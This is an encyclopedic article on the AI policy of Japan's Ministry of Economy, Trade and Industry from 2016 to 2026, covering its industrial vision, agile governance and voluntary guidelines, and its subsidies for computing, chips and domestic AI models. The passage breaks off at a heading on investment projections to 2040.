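# Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and AI policy, 2016 to 2026

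## METI's 2016–2017 vision for AI and industry

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs Japan's industrial policy. Since 2016 it has shaped the country's approach to artificial intelligence by forecasting AI's effects on industry, writing voluntary rules for companies, and paying for computing power and Japanese AI models. Scholars still argue over how much its predecessor, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, contributed to Japan's postwar boom. Nakai, in *Japan and Emerging Technologies*, describes two interpretations of Japanese policy-making, one in which officials steer policy for the good of the whole economy and another in which politicians steer it towards their voters.

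METI works mostly through persuasion and funding. It convenes advisory councils, where officials draft a plan and professors and executives debate it. It pays subsidies and funds research, often through an agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO). It also issues guidance that it expects companies to follow, though they face no legal penalty if they don't.

Three other bodies matter for AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) handles telecommunications, the education and science ministry handles schools, universities and basic research, and the Cabinet Office coordinates across ministries. In practice, their responsibilities overlap. According to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, only MIC and METI have any expertise in AI technology, and the Cabinet Office relies on staff they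 lend it for short periods.

METI's first large statement on AI came from its standing advisory council, the Industrial Structure Council. In August 2015 the council set up a committee on the future of industry, chaired by Motoshige Ito of the University of Tokyo, with nine other government bodies taking part. METI published the resulting New Industrial Structure Vision as an interim report on 27 April 2016 and a final report on 30 May 2017.

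### The case for real data

In its 2016 interim report, *新産業構造ビジョン*, METI warned that Japan's falling population would soon limit both domestic demand and the supply of workers. It presented networked sensors, big data, AI and robots as a way to overcome these limits, because together they let a company record almost any activity, analyse the record and act on it. METI concluded that value would move to whoever held data and used it fastest, and that early leaders would take most of the market.

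Japan had already lost one such contest, the competition over *virtual data*, which METI called the "first act". Virtual data meant what users type into websites and the sound and video that web services send out. Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon had built their platforms on it. METI's final report, *新産業構造ビジョン* (2017), used video games to illustrate the effects of losing. Game makers had kept the earnings when games ran on dedicated consoles, but on smartphones they had to sell through Apple's and Google's app stores, and METI compared them to tenant farmers.

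Yutaka Matsuo, a deep-learning researcher at the University of Tokyo, told the committee why Japan had little hope of reversing this. Japan once had its own search engines, online shops and social networks. He argued that they lost because they were not in English, and the English-speaking market was about ten times larger in advertising and three times larger in online retail.

The "second act" would depend on *real data*, which METI defined as data that networked sensors collect directly from activity in the physical world, such as a person's daily life or the running of a machine. METI thought no one dominated this area yet. It saw American internet companies moving from the web into factories, and industrial companies such as Siemens and Bosch moving from factories onto the web. Where the AI would run mattered a great deal to a country that sells machinery. If it runs in a cloud service,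 factory equipment becomes a cheap device that executes commands, whereas equipment that runs the AI itself keeps its value.

METI then listed what Japan brought to the contest:

- **Sources of data.** Japanese companies made about 46% of the world's CMOS image sensors and nearly all its force sensors. Universal health insurance, with about 96% of claims in electronic form, gave the country an unusually complete medical record.
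- **Hardware to put AI into.** Japanese makers held about 30% of the world market for passenger cars and about 57% of the market for robots and their core parts.
- **Urgent problems.** An ageing society with too few carers and drivers had strong reasons to accept new technology early, and could sell the solutions to countries that aged later.

Matsuo explained the technical connection between these assets and AI. He said deep learning had given machines eyes for the first time, and he compared the likely result to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that one theory attributes to the evolution of sight. He expected the software itself to become a commodity, while data and hardware, both of which Japan had, would stay scarce.

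One of three weak points in METI's vision was that Japan would gain little from owning sensors if others did everything that followed. METI's own ratings pointed to this problem. The slide version of its interim report, *新産業構造ビジョン* (2016), rated Japan strong in sensing and in putting products into use, but weak in the steps between, where companies pool data, write software and train AI.

A participant raised a related worry at the committee's last meeting, on 29 May 2017. The minutes, METI's *産業構造審議会 新産業構造部会 第１７回 議事録*, record his view that Japan had fallen decisively behind in cloud computing, further than in perhaps any other field of technology since the war. Because connected services can cross borders, he said, foreign companies could supply the whole connected society and leave little of the value in Japan. He wanted a sober public assessment of where the country stood. His concern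 also applies to real data, which has to be stored on servers.

The third weakness, visible only in hindsight, is that the vision gave Japan no plan for language AI, which came first. In Matsuo's timeline, which METI reprinted in the final report, machines would master recognition, then skilled movement, and finally language and office work, towards 2030. But ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and models of its kind learn largely from text on the web, part of the virtual data that METI had written off as a lost contest. This did not disprove METI's bet on real data, which came back in the 2020s under the name of physical AI.

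METI described the obstacles as mostly domestic. Japanese companies kept data inside the firm, the business group or the sector, and preferred to build everything themselves. In one survey cited in METI's slides, companies did 61% of their research and development alone and under 1% with Japanese start-ups, and they shelved 63% of the ideas they did not bring to market. METI proposed separating the data that gives a company a competitive advantage from the data that everyone gains by pooling, such as three-dimensional road maps for automated cars or early signs of failure in chemical plants. It also called for model contract terms on data, and the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese Industry and Policy News* (2017) reported the first contract guidelines a year later.

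In the final report, METI named five "walls": rigid rules, an employment and training system that held back the young, declining strength in science, too little investment in the future, and poor conditions for using data and AI. When a regulation forbade trials, a company could not collect data to prove that anyone needed its new service, and the regulator would not change the regulation without that proof. METI wanted to solve this problem with a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the government relaxes rules for a limited group and time.

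### Two scenarios for 2030

METI presented the country with a choice between painful change and stable decline, and made projections for each. The projections below are from the 2016 slides. Changes in employment are relative to fiscal 2015, when 63.3 million people were employed.

| Projection to fiscal 2030 | Leave things as they are | Transform |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal growth per year | 1.4% | 3.5% |
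| Real growth per year | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Wage growth per year | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| Nominal GDP in 2030 | ¥624 trillion | ¥846 trillion |
| All jobs | −7.35 million | −1.61 million |
| Planning, marketing and research jobs | −1.36 million | +0.96 million |
| Manufacturing and procurement jobs | −2.62 million | −2.97 million |
| Back-office jobs | −1.45 million | −1.43 million |

Manufacturing and procurement would lose more jobs if Japan transforms than if it does not, and back offices would lose about the same number either way. The gains would come mainly in services where customers value dealing with a person (1.79 million more jobs) and in sales that depend on advice and trust (1.14 million more).

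METI assumed a good part of the difference between the columns, so these figures are not purely a forecast of AI's effect on the economy. For the first scenario it used a labour-force projection with zero growth and no change in who works, and for the second a projection from the same institute with economic revival and more people in work. Some of the 5.7 million-job gap between the scenarios therefore has nothing to do with AI. METI also assumed higher inflation in the second scenario, which accounts for about two-fifths of the gap in nominal growth. For occupations, METI started from estimates by Nomura Research Institute and the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of how easily computers could replace each one. It then assumed that hard-to-replace jobs would grow and easy-to-replace jobs would shrink.

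METI warned that the estimates would need revising as circumstances changed. They are best read as the ministry's view of what was at stake.

### Society 5.0, Connected Industries and the four fields

The final report uses three slogans, which METI arranged in a hierarchy. *Society 5.0* is the future society that Japan should aim for, *Connected Industries* is the form of industry that would bring it about, and the *fourth industrial revolution* is the underlying technology.

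Society 5.0 was a government-wide vision from the national science plan for 2016 onwards. It is numbered fifth because it follows hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. The plan describes a society that joins digital and physical space to give people the goods and services they need, when they need them, whatever their age, sex, region or language.

METI introduced its own concept, Connected Industries, in 2017. Its website defines the term as industries that create value and solve social problems by connecting data, technologies, people and organisations. The concept is in effect a programme to address the complaint about barriers between companies. One of METI's examples is a robot maker that joined with a deep-learning start-up to build a shared data platform for factories.

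METI and the Japanese government borrowed the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", and Germany already had a national programme with a similar name, Industrie 4.0. METI counted steam as the first revolution, electricity and motors as the second, and computers as the third. In the fourth, AI uses large amounts of data to work out the best action on its own.

The order was new in 2017. A year earlier METI had used "Society 5.0" as little more than a label on one of seven policy headings, the one about innovation and research. By the final report it stood at the top, and the ministry organised its plans around things people do rather than around existing industries. It chose four strategic fields:

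- moving, for both people and goods;
- producing and obtaining things, which covers factories and supply chains;
- staying healthy and active throughout life;
- living, which covers new kinds of town, the sharing economy and financial technology.

Each field had goals for around the 2030s, and METI worked backwards from them to set earlier milestones. It wanted to halve the accidents that drivers cause, add five years to healthy life expectancy, and halve the number of people needing care in 2035, which it projected at 8.16 million.

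Committee members liked the plan but doubted it would be carried out. Several said it was still too weak on the hard part, getting Japanese companies to sell or close old businesses. One, from a state-backed investment fund, said that most of the industry restructuring he had seen there came after a company had already failed. Another asked METI to check every month whether the members' own organisations were doing what the members had recommended. He said that if half had done nothing after a year, Japan was probably hopeless.

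### From METI's vision to national AI strategies

In May 2015 the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public institute under METI, opened its Artificial Intelligence Research Center. The centre's job, according to METI's *Artificial Intelligence* page, is to link basic research to commercial use. It also leads a NEDO-funded project on core technologies for AI and robots, which was the main channel for METI's AI research as of early 2019.

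MIC and the education ministry had their own centres. In April 2016 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe ordered the three ministries to work under a single Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council, with a joint secretariat. The council issued Japan's first national AI strategy in March 2017, two months before METI's final report. Its priorities were productivity, health and care, mobility, and information security, three of which overlapped with METI's fields.

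The strategy lasted two years. CSIS attributes its failure to "inconsistent government frameworks", which disrupted its execution and led the government to create a new advisory body. Consistent with this, government spending on AI fell from ¥77.2 billion in 2016 to ¥72.2 billion in 2017, the year of the strategy, according to Cabinet Office figures that Nakai cites.

The replacement, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019), gives a different reason. It cites fierce competition among companies from the United States, China and elsewhere, along with unforeseen technical advances, and admits that Japan had fallen behind. The two explanations can both be true, but they call for different remedies, and a new strategy document does little about ministries with conflicting aims.

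The 2019 strategy put education and research first, but one of its four objectives kept METI's central goal, which was for Japan to lead in applying AI to "real-world industry". This meant fields such as medicine, farming, logistics and manufacturing, where value comes from dealing with people, nature and hardware. The strategy left online retail and social networks for future study. By its calculation, Japan would need nominal productivity growth of more than 6% a year to match American, German and French labour productivity in about ten years. METI's optimistic scenario of 2016 implied less than 4%.

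AI-related budgets later reached ¥388.6 billion in 2019 and ¥515.0 billion in 2020, by Nakai's count, which includes education. An education ministry programme to give every pupil a computer and a fast connection made up about 60% of the 2019 figure and 45% of the 2020 figure. A third strategy, in April 2022, shifted the emphasis again, to getting AI into use across society.

### Two dated targets

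The vision's main goals are set for the 2030s, but several milestones had a 2020 deadline, including remotely supervised unmanned farm machinery and an increase of at least one year in healthy life expectancy. The two other 2020 milestones most relevant to the case for real data began as instructions from the prime minister, which METI built into its plans.

One concerned driverless transport. The government was to have the rules and infrastructure ready for unmanned mobility services at the Tokyo Olympics and Paralympics, and for automated driving on motorways. The roadmap in METI's summary of the final report, *Society5.0・Connected Industriesを実現する「新産業構造ビジョン」*, went further and set 2020 as the date for the unmanned services themselves. CSIS notes that Japan reformed its safety rules for automated driving that year. At the Games, held a year late, Toyota ran automated shuttles in the athletes'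 village with an operator on board each one. It suspended them for several days after a shuttle hit a visually impaired judo competitor. A small, regular service with no driver began in May 2023, about three years late, in Eiheiji, one of four places that METI had picked for trials in 2017.

METI's other target, for factory data, was at least 50 advanced cases by 2020 of companies using sensor data across organisational lines. It is unclear whether the ministry reached it. Reaching it would not necessarily show that companies were sharing data with each other, because in the interim report METI counted sharing between factories, between companies, and between a factory and its own head office. A manufacturer could therefore add to the total without sharing any data outside the company, even though the target was meant to remove barriers to such sharing. In June 2019, the new AI strategy still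 described real-world industry as full of information that nobody had systematically collected.

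## From agile governance to voluntary AI guidelines, 2018–2026

Companies that wanted to share data, or to pay someone to build AI from it, often could not agree on a contract. METI had called for model contract terms in 2016, but its early guidelines covered only data. On 15 June 2018 it issued the Contract Guidance on Utilization of AI and Data, which added a part on AI. Companies may copy its sample clauses, change them or ignore them.

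The hardest question was who controls a trained model. *8 Points about AI Development Agreements*, a guide by the law firm STORIA, describes the typical dispute, in which a customer gives a vendor raw data to train a model. The customer wants the model to itself because the data contain its trade secrets and it paid for the work, while the vendor wants to reuse what it built. According to STORIA, negotiations could take so long that the parties gave up or fell behind their competitors.

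The guidance also explained why a customer would struggle to hold the vendor liable for damage from the software. As STORIA summarises it, a vendor cannot guarantee how a model will perform on data it was not trained on, and the cause of an error is hard to trace. Performance also depends on the training data and the customer's inputs. The two sides therefore had good reason to divide the risk in the contract.

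METI based the guidance on real negotiations. Companies brought eleven cases, six about data and five about AI, to a working group made up mostly of lawyers, a process METI compared in its slides to an advice clinic. The cases came from fields such as cars, industrial machinery, materials and logistics, and METI published the guidance together with the issues they raised.

### The three Governance Innovation reports

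In 2019 METI set up a study group on what the state should require of companies, chaired by the economist Noriyuki Yanagawa of the University of Tokyo. The group produced three *Governance Innovation* reports, in 2020, 2021 and 2022, on how to regulate Society 5.0.

In the first report, METI's group counted more than 240 Japanese laws that regulate particular types of business in much the same way. Each law prescribes what a company must do, officials inspect the company periodically, and regulators or courts punish violations. The group thought this had worked while technology changed slowly and people made all the decisions. But detailed rules for AI soon go out of date, and officials cannot tell from outside what the software is doing. If nobody could have predicted an AI system's behaviour, punishing one person may not prevent the next accident. Yanagawa added that laws take a long time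 to revise, a problem he considered especially Japanese and possibly due to lawmakers' anxiety to avoid mistakes.

The group wanted governance to serve three purposes, which METI illustrated with examples in the third report:

- Governance *for* innovation removes legal obstacles to new products and services. A law of 2018, for instance, made it explicitly legal for people to rent out rooms in their homes.
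- Governance *of* innovation controls the risks. METI's examples include a "smart city" project in Toronto that Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs cancelled in 2020, after residents objected to its plans for their data.
- Governance *by* innovation uses technology to do the checking, such as sensors that replace visual inspections of a factory.

The main proposal was that law should set goals, such as safety, privacy and fair competition, and let companies choose how to meet them. A high-pressure gas plant, for example, must normally shut down once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, plants with networked sensors and advanced risk management have been allowed to run for up to eight years without stopping, though they must still carry out inspections.

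METI acknowledged that goals alone can leave companies unsure what the law forbids and give officials too much discretion. It wanted companies, users and experts to supply the missing detail through *soft law*, guidance that carries no legal penalty. Companies would also have to "comply and explain" by showing the public how they meet a goal. Under the older corporate rule of "comply or explain", a company must explain itself only when it departs from a principle.

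The second report named the whole approach *agile governance*. METI described it as a cycle:

1. Analyse the circumstances and the risks.
2. Set goals.
3. Design the technology, organisation and rules to meet them.
4. Operate the system, monitor it and disclose the results.
5. Evaluate whether it has met the goals, and redesign it if not.
6. Check whether circumstances have changed, and revise the goals themselves if necessary.

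Under agile governance, unlike self-regulation, the state sets the legal goals and keeps the power to punish. The first report warned that self-regulating industries have a conflict of interest and that their rules have not gone through a democratic process. The table compares the three approaches as METI described them.

| | Detailed law | Self-regulation | Agile governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals? | The state | Companies or industry bodies | The state, with companies and the public |
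| Who chooses the means? | The state | Companies or industry bodies | Companies, helped by non-binding guidelines |
| Who checks? | Officials, at intervals | Companies | Companies, officials and the public, using live data where possible |
| What follows a failure? | A penalty for whoever was at fault | Correction by the company, or expulsion from the industry body | A penalty that reflects the harm, with leniency for companies that help investigators |

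### An example: the self-driving car

METI applied the model to self-driving cars in an attachment to the first report. The safety of an ordinary car depends on its hardware and its driver. In a self-driving car, software does much of the driving, and the manufacturer can change that software remotely at any time. Periodic hardware inspections would therefore miss much of what affects the car's safety.

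The government's safety guidelines of September 2018 had already set the goal that a self-driving car, when operating within the conditions it was designed for, must cause no accident that its maker could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. The guidelines add ten requirements, including cyber security and a data recorder, but set no specific technical standards, so manufacturers can meet the requirements in different ways.

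METI expected cars to send operating data in real time so that the system could monitor itself constantly. After an accident, investigators would look for the technical cause, as the National Transportation Safety Board does in the United States, and manufacturers would use the findings to improve the design. Some of this is conventional regulation, such as the rule that a manufacturer needs the transport minister's permission before it sends out software that modifies cars already on the road.

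Enforcement was the least developed part. Under Japanese criminal law, prosecutors may charge individual engineers with negligence after a fatal accident, which gives a company a reason to hide what it knows. METI suggested studying deferred prosecution, in which prosecutors hold off on charges if a company discloses its data, fixes the fault and compensates victims.

In the first report, METI also cited Volkswagen as evidence that outside inspection is difficult, because the company's software lowered its cars' emissions during tests and went undetected for about six years. But Volkswagen had the best information about its cars and used it to cheat. The example therefore also shows how much the model depends on honest disclosure, since live data would help only if regulators could trust its source.

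### From AI principles to company practice

The ministries had divided the work on AI. MIC proposed principles for AI research to the other G7 countries in 2016, then published draft guidelines for AI research and development in 2017 and guidelines for AI use in 2019. In March 2019, the council behind that year's AI strategy adopted seven "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI". METI worked on how companies should put such principles into practice.

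METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), written by an expert group, set out the ministry's position. It distinguished guidelines that explain each principle in turn, as MIC's did, from guidelines that build the principles into a company's procedures, as Singapore's did. METI chose the second kind. Members of an AI industry group had tried to turn the principles into internal rules and found that they needed more practical guidance to connect the two.

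The expert group published its report in July 2021, less than three months after the European Commission proposed binding rules for high-risk AI. It concluded that binding requirements for AI across all sectors were "unnecessary at the moment". Its case rested on several points:

- The same technology carries different risks in different uses. Facial recognition that unlocks a phone raises fewer problems than cameras that watch everyone in a city.
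- In fields such as cars and medicine, existing regulators already understand safety and can adapt their own rules.
- Detailed rules may hinder innovation, and new technology may remove some of the risks.
- Companies preferred soft law, and the government was teaching consumers about AI through a handbook.

The last point is the weakest, although the group gave it as the immediate basis for its conclusion. Many of the industry views came from comments sent to the European Commission, and many of those commenters accepted binding rules for high-risk uses in theory, provided the scope was narrow. The group also conceded that better-informed consumers would not be enough. The point about different uses is stronger, but it only counts against a single law for all AI, and the group did not rule out binding rules on particular uses.

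METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1* (2022) then gave practical advice on applying the agile cycle inside a company. Under this advice, managers first consider what harm an AI system could do, whether the public would accept it, and how much experience the company has. They may then decide not to build it, limit it to low-risk uses, or go ahead and manage the risks. A company that sets no AI governance goals because it expects little harm should be ready to explain why. People who did not design or run the management system should evaluate it.

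In 2021, METI's experts warned that companies might have too little incentive to use such guidelines. They suggested giving companies that respect the principles extra points when they bid for government contracts, and running a survey to find out how many companies were using the guidelines and why others were not.

The Japan Deep Learning Association's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #9* (2021), which covers a meeting that February, reports that AI vendors had failed to convince clients that they needed risk assessments, and that clients were not asking for them. It also records a stronger demand for checklists in Japan than abroad. This was awkward for METI, because agile governance assumes that companies want to choose their own methods. METI's expert group had heard that companies might treat even a voluntary checklist as compulsory.

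### The AI Guidelines for Business

By 2023 a company looking for official advice on AI had to consult several documents from two ministries, MIC and METI, and most of these documents predated the spread of generative AI. That May the government created an AI Strategy Council, which had the two ministries combine their work. In April 2024 the ministries replaced MIC's two sets of guidelines and METI's one with the AI Guidelines for Business.

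The current edition, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), addresses three kinds of organisation, including public bodies:

- *AI developers* build and train models and systems.
- *AI providers* put those systems into products and services.
- *AI business users* use them in their work.

One company can have more than one of these roles. METI's 2022 guidelines covered developers, operators and data providers. The merged guidelines added ordinary business users and dropped data providers, making the organisations that develop, provide or use AI responsible for the data instead.

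The guidelines have ten principles: human-centred AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. These are close to the seven principles of 2019, but the ministries added safety and split a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency into three. The main text covers why the principles matter and what each kind of organisation should do, and an appendix covers how to do it.

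The ministries plan to keep revising the guidelines, in line with agile governance. Version 1.1 came out on 28 March 2025 and, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), updated the advice on developing, providing and using AI. Version 1.2, of 31 March 2026, extended the guidelines to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It also reflected the AI Promotion Act of 2025 and the separate guidelines that the new AI Strategic Headquarters issued that December.

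AI agents make the three roles harder to apply. MIC and METI expect a business user to operate a system as its provider intended. That expectation is fairly clear for software that sorts invoices, but less clear for an agent that chooses its own steps. Under version 1.2, a developer's responsibilities continue after release and include further training to keep a model's behaviour in line with human intentions and values.

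The guidelines are also meant to fit with the *Hiroshima AI Process*, which the G7 countries began under Japan's presidency in 2023 to agree on international rules for generative AI. The G7 completed a policy framework that December, and MIC and METI included its guiding principles in the guidelines. This gives Japanese companies some assurance that the guidelines match what other G7 governments expect, but the ministries tell companies that work across borders that they must still obey local law.

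### Does voluntary guidance work?

Supporters of soft law in Japan make two main arguments. One is that guidelines can be updated faster than laws. Yanagawa complained that laws are slow to change, whereas the ministries have published new versions of the AI guidelines about once a year. The other is that Japanese companies tend to follow official guidance even when they don't have to. Some companies told METI's expert group that they feared a non-binding list would become an obligation in practice. The group also cited Simon Deakin of the University of Cambridge, who argued that Japanese companies' habit of weighing the interests of employees and society may make them well suited to managing new technology.

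Fear of an unofficial obligation suggests that guidance has influence, but it is little evidence of how well companies assess risks. A company that follows every item mechanically also gets few of the benefits of flexibility.

Reporting under the Hiroshima code of conduct gives a better measure of voluntary disclosure. In December 2024 the G7 agreed on a system for organisations to report how they follow the code. By March 2026, 25 organisations had reported, nine of them Japanese companies, according to MIC and METI. Japan's share is large, but these companies chose to take part, and there are far too few of them to show how the thousands of ordinary business users behave.

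METI expected guidelines to help small firms most, because these firms cannot afford to work out compliance alone. But they also have the fewest people to read a long document and its appendix and decide which parts apply. In February 2025 METI issued a simpler document, a checklist for contracts on using and developing AI. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes it as a practical format that companies unfamiliar with AI can use. It meets the demand for checklists better than the agile cycle does, though a small customer may still lack the bargaining power to change a large vendor's terms.

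Soft law has even less effect on people who mean harm. The guidelines warn of AI-generated disinformation, but someone who spreads it deliberately has no reason to follow them. The guidelines also cannot force a company to reveal a problem it would rather hide. In one of METI's own examples, the information came from a whistle-blower, a former Facebook employee who in 2021 accused the company of knowing that its services could cause harm and putting profit first.

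METI's original model addressed this by combining guidelines with legal goals, compulsory disclosure of some information and penalties. For AI, the ministries wrote the guidelines first, when Japan had no general AI law to set the goals. Privacy, product safety and criminal law still applied, but the result was closer to self-regulation than the *Governance Innovation* reports had recommended. A 2024 proposal to regulate the most advanced models by law would have moved Japan nearer to METI's original model.

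Civil liability could also give companies a reason to take care, but the rules are uncertain. METI's experts noted in 2021 that victims may get no compensation if they cannot show whose negligence caused the harm, or if the provider cannot pay. They did not settle whether AI needs separate liability rules. If courts treated the guidelines as a standard of reasonable care, companies that ignored them could have to pay damages even without a new law.

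The government can also make subsidies conditional on following its guidance. The agriculture ministry (MAFF) wrote its own version of the contract guidance, the *Guideline on Contracts Regarding Utilization of AI and Data in Agricultural Sector*, to make farmers more comfortable about sharing their data. MAFF requires compliance with the guideline for the "smart agriculture" machinery, facilities and services it subsidizes. A supplier can still ignore the guideline, but its customers then lose the subsidy.

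## Subsidies for computing power, chips and domestic AI models

METI has more influence over companies through funding than through guidance, and after ChatGPT's release it had far more to spend on AI. In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council concluded that Japan needed its own ability to develop generative AI as soon as possible. METI could act quickly because a law on critical supplies and a NEDO research fund for communications technology already allowed it to pay companies. METI's *「競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について* justifies using the communications fund on the grounds that generative AI will be a "killer application" for the networks that follow 5G.

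By fiscal 2026, which began in April, METI was committing ¥387.3 billion to a single AI project, almost as much as Nakai counts for AI across the whole government in 2019.

### Cloud subsidies

The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets the government subsidise goods and services that the country could not easily do without. In December 2022 the government put cloud services on the first list of these, along with antibiotics, batteries and chips. To get a subsidy, a company submits a plan for supplying the service reliably. If the minister approves it, the state pays part of the cost and the company reports on its progress every year.

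Sakura Internet, a data-centre company from Osaka, qualified for up to ¥6.8 billion in subsidies in 2023, about half of what it planned to spend on computing for AI. In April 2024 METI approved another ¥72.5 billion for five companies, including the telecoms operator KDDI (Chiang and Chen, *Japan's GenAI boost*). Sakura's share was up to ¥50.1 billion. A month later SoftBank, another telecoms operator, qualified for up to ¥42.1 billion.

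These subsidies were a late response to a committee member's 2017 warning to METI that Japan was decisively behind in cloud computing. They put more AI chips in data centres run by Japanese companies, but most of the chips still come from the American company Nvidia. A subsidy to a data centre's owner also does not ensure that anyone in Japan can afford to train a model there.

### GENIAC

METI addressed that second problem with GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, which it and NEDO launched in February 2024. GENIAC pays part of what developers spend on computing power for *foundation models*, large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

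In the fourth and current cycle, NEDO pays half the cost for large companies and two-thirds for smaller companies and start-ups (NEDO, 2026). The subsidy has no upper limit per project and normally lasts six months. Applicants must find their own supplier and state how much capacity they will use, when, and at what price. The subsidy can also cover running a model for outside users, provided the developer charges them nothing during the project. METI gives applicants credit in the selection for planning this, because it brings the model closer to practical use.

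Ten developers took part in the first cycle, which ran until August 2024, and 20 companies in the second, from October 2024 to April 2025. The third cycle ended in March 2026, and METI selected 16 projects for the fourth (*Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models*, 2026). NEDO's list of themes includes models for self-driving cars, pharmacy, anime and real-time speech, as well as a model for business use that produces fewer false statements. In the third cycle, the online retailer Rakuten set out to build a Japanese language model with a better memory for long interactions, according to RCR Wireless' *Rakuten gets involved in Japanese gen AI initiative*.

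One model from the first cycle came from a project at Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo. A team of 229 people built it in about four months, with a wider community of more than 3,000, and made it open for others to use. The team told METI that it outperformed every other Japanese model in dialogue and composition. The skills people gained by training it may last longer than the model itself, since language models go out of date within months.

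METI's *Final Presentation Session Held for GENIAC Cycle 1 Developers!* (2024) says large cloud companies supplied the computing power for that cycle. One of them was Google, so some of the money for domestic AI went to an American company.

In 2026 METI also redirected GENIAC towards real data, an earlier interest of the ministry. METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes* (2026) announced nine projects on preparing factory and other company data for use in AI, and two on models that control vehicles, drones or ships. METI reasoned that developers had already made heavy use of public web data, which makes the data inside companies more valuable.

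### The ¥10 trillion framework and Rapidus

METI has spent much more on chips than on AI models. Its *Fourth Report of the Committee on New Direction* (2025) counts about ¥4 trillion in digital-industry funding from the supplementary budgets of fiscal 2021 to 2023. This included support for Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, and for a factory in Kumamoto run by Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading maker of advanced chips.

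In November 2024 the government announced a framework to provide at least ¥10 trillion in public support for AI and chips by fiscal 2030. The support consisted of about ¥6 trillion in subsidies and research contracts and at least ¥4 trillion in investments and loan guarantees, some of which the state could recover.

METI's largest bet is on Rapidus, a chipmaker backed in 2022 by eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony, NTT, SoftBank and NEC. Rapidus aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027, using technology it developed with IBM. Japanese makers of processor chips had stopped at around 40 nanometres, so Rapidus is trying to skip several generations. The eight companies initially invested ¥7.3 billion, while METI had approved about ¥1.7 trillion by April 2025, so the state carries most of the risk.

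Rapidus had working prototype transistors in July 2025, a technical achievement. But a chip factory makes money only if most of the chips on each wafer work and customers trust it enough to design products for it, and TSMC has decades of experience in achieving both.

### Noetra and the national model for robots

On 30 June 2026 METI announced that it would pay ¥387.3 billion that fiscal year for a Japanese foundation model for *physical AI*, meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project*, 2026). The model will be *multimodal*, handling images, video and sound as well as text. Support could reach ¥1 trillion, or about $6.2 billion, over five years. Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* that the later payments depend on progress.

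NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧* names two recipients, METI's research institute AIST and Noetra, a new company whose earlier name translates as Japan AI Foundation Model Development. Noetra has 44 investors in all, and its core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. Its chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, came from SoftBank and has called the company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*). Many of its engineers are on loan from the core members, AIST and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI start-up that has also invested (Preferred Networks, 2026).

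Noetra will build the model while AIST leads more exploratory research. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), 13 research institutions will take part, including the universities of Oxford and Cambridge.

The financial terms are more generous than GENIAC's because this is a commissioned project, and NEDO normally pays the whole cost of research it commissions. In return, NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026) reserves ownership of the model's intellectual property for the agency, although contractors on Japanese state research can usually keep theirs. Noetra must also make the trained model widely available to Japanese developers and users. NEDO imposes these conditions because it regards the model as infrastructure, which no single company should control.

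The company's plan, from NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), fits closely with the targets in NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*.

| Fiscal year (ends the following March) | Noetra's plan | NEDO's target |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A reasoning model with advanced Japanese | None |
| 2028 | A model that handles text, images, video and audio together | The same abilities, plus generating artificial data to train companies' own models |
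| 2030 | "Real-world Native AI" that understands space and physical properties | A model that combines physical information with text, images, video and audio in its reasoning |

Noetra plans to install about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips in Sakai, near Osaka. Construction should start in April 2027, and the site should open in June 2028. Until then, the company will rent computing power from Japanese providers.

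Outside experts will review the project every year, and NEDO can change the targets or stop the work. But the targets describe abilities and set no scores. Applicants had to propose the figures, and a committee will revise the measures annually because the field has no settled test for multimodal models. Annual revision is sensible when AI changes so fast, but it also makes lowering a target easier than cancelling the project. The first contract also ends in March 2028, so NEDO must decide whether to continue about three months before the new computing site is due to open.

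METI publicly launched the project as FRONTia on 16 July 2026. Five days later, the cabinet adopted a growth strategy that made physical AI a priority (吳, 2026, *日本政府聯手44企業發展實體AI 盼藉製造數據優勢突圍*). Noetra's first model could come out by March 2027.

FRONTia also serves the government's wider policy on robots, set out in its AI Robotics Strategy of March 2026. At the launch, an official said METI wanted 10 million robots at work in Japan by fiscal 2040 (METI, 2026). The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, listed the main uses as caring for older people, responding to disasters, saving labour in factories and dismantling the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. He argued that Japan's ageing population and frequent disasters give it data that other countries lack. The government also hopes to win more than 30% of a world robot market worth ¥60 trillion by 2040, 台灣產經新聞網 reported. That is well below the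 57% share that METI cited in 2016, although the new figure probably covers many more kinds of robot.

### Investment projections to 2040

In June 2026 the government projected investment in AI and chips up to fiscal 2040:

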